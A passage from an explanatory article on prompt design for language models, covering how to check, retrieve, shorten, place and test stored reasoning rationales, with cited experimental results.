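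Adding nine irrelevant facts to the necessary one lowered the model's score only from 74.7% to 73.7%, a difference of three questions. This suggests that a designer should include an item when in doubt, but only if the items are short and do not compete. Huang's ten facts take up perhaps a hundred tokens, and no two share a subject. Nine thinking traces for similar problems are much longer and can suggest wrong methods. The model, FLAN-T5-large, is also small and several years old.

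A low k leaves a rationale out of the prompt for one question, but deleting it from the store makes it unavailable for every later question. So it is safer to keep a large store and be strict about what enters each prompt.

### An order of work

The evidence suggests checking the rationales first. Zhang and colleagues discarded all solutions that were incomplete or had wrong answers before building their store, and they did not test a store with errors in it. The check should come before shortening, because a summary of a faulty solution may leave out the working that reveals the fault. But the check may also remove some useful rationales, since small models have done well with their own wrong solutions to familiar problems. The designer of an agent memory also has to look for lessons that contradict each other and delete the outdated one.

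Rationales can be chosen by method as well as by similarity. Zhang and colleagues had a model label each stored problem and each new question with its field, likely solution strategy, type and complexity, then searched by comparing labels instead of questions. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.0% with five-word steps and no retrieved items, 50.2% with random items, 53.2% with those whose questions were most similar, and 56.2% with those whose labels matched best. Random items gave more than half of the gain from the best-matching labels, and the advantage of labels over question similarity is 15 problems, which could be chance. Labelling each question took about 0.7 seconds. In the invented tap problem, a label such as "combined rates of work" would lead to the fence rationale, provided the model recognized the type of problem before solving it.

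The encoder can also find several candidates for a model to choose from. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the agent succeeded 56.1% of the time with the encoder's top choice, 44.8% with a random choice from its top five, and 62.3% with a model's choice from the same five. Always choosing the best of the five would have added only another 1.8 points. The agent's prompt never contained more than one record, so the wider search helped without making the prompt longer.

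Shortening comes third. For a strong model, it is sensible to try pieces of the trace of about 512 tokens first, because they need no rewriting. For a small model, step sheets are the better choice on present evidence. A rewritten rationale should say when the method works and omit the original problem's numbers and final answer, which a model might copy. The designer should keep the full trace in the store in case the short version leaves out something needed.

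Placement comes fourth and matters mainly in longer prompts. The best rationales belong at the beginning and end, and a smoother order may help the rest.

The last step is to test the finished prompt against one with no rationales. Honda and colleagues likewise recommend a small trial for each new task, since nobody can reliably predict which tasks benefit from many examples. The neutral-text control described earlier is also worth running. When Zhao and colleagues replaced ReasoningBank's lessons with strings of meaningless symbols, an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as with the real lessons, and better than with no lessons section. Having a block of text there had helped, but the content of the lessons had added little. If a designer's own test gives the same result, a fixed line of instruction might work as well as the whole store of rationales, and would be worth trying before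 spending more on retrieval.
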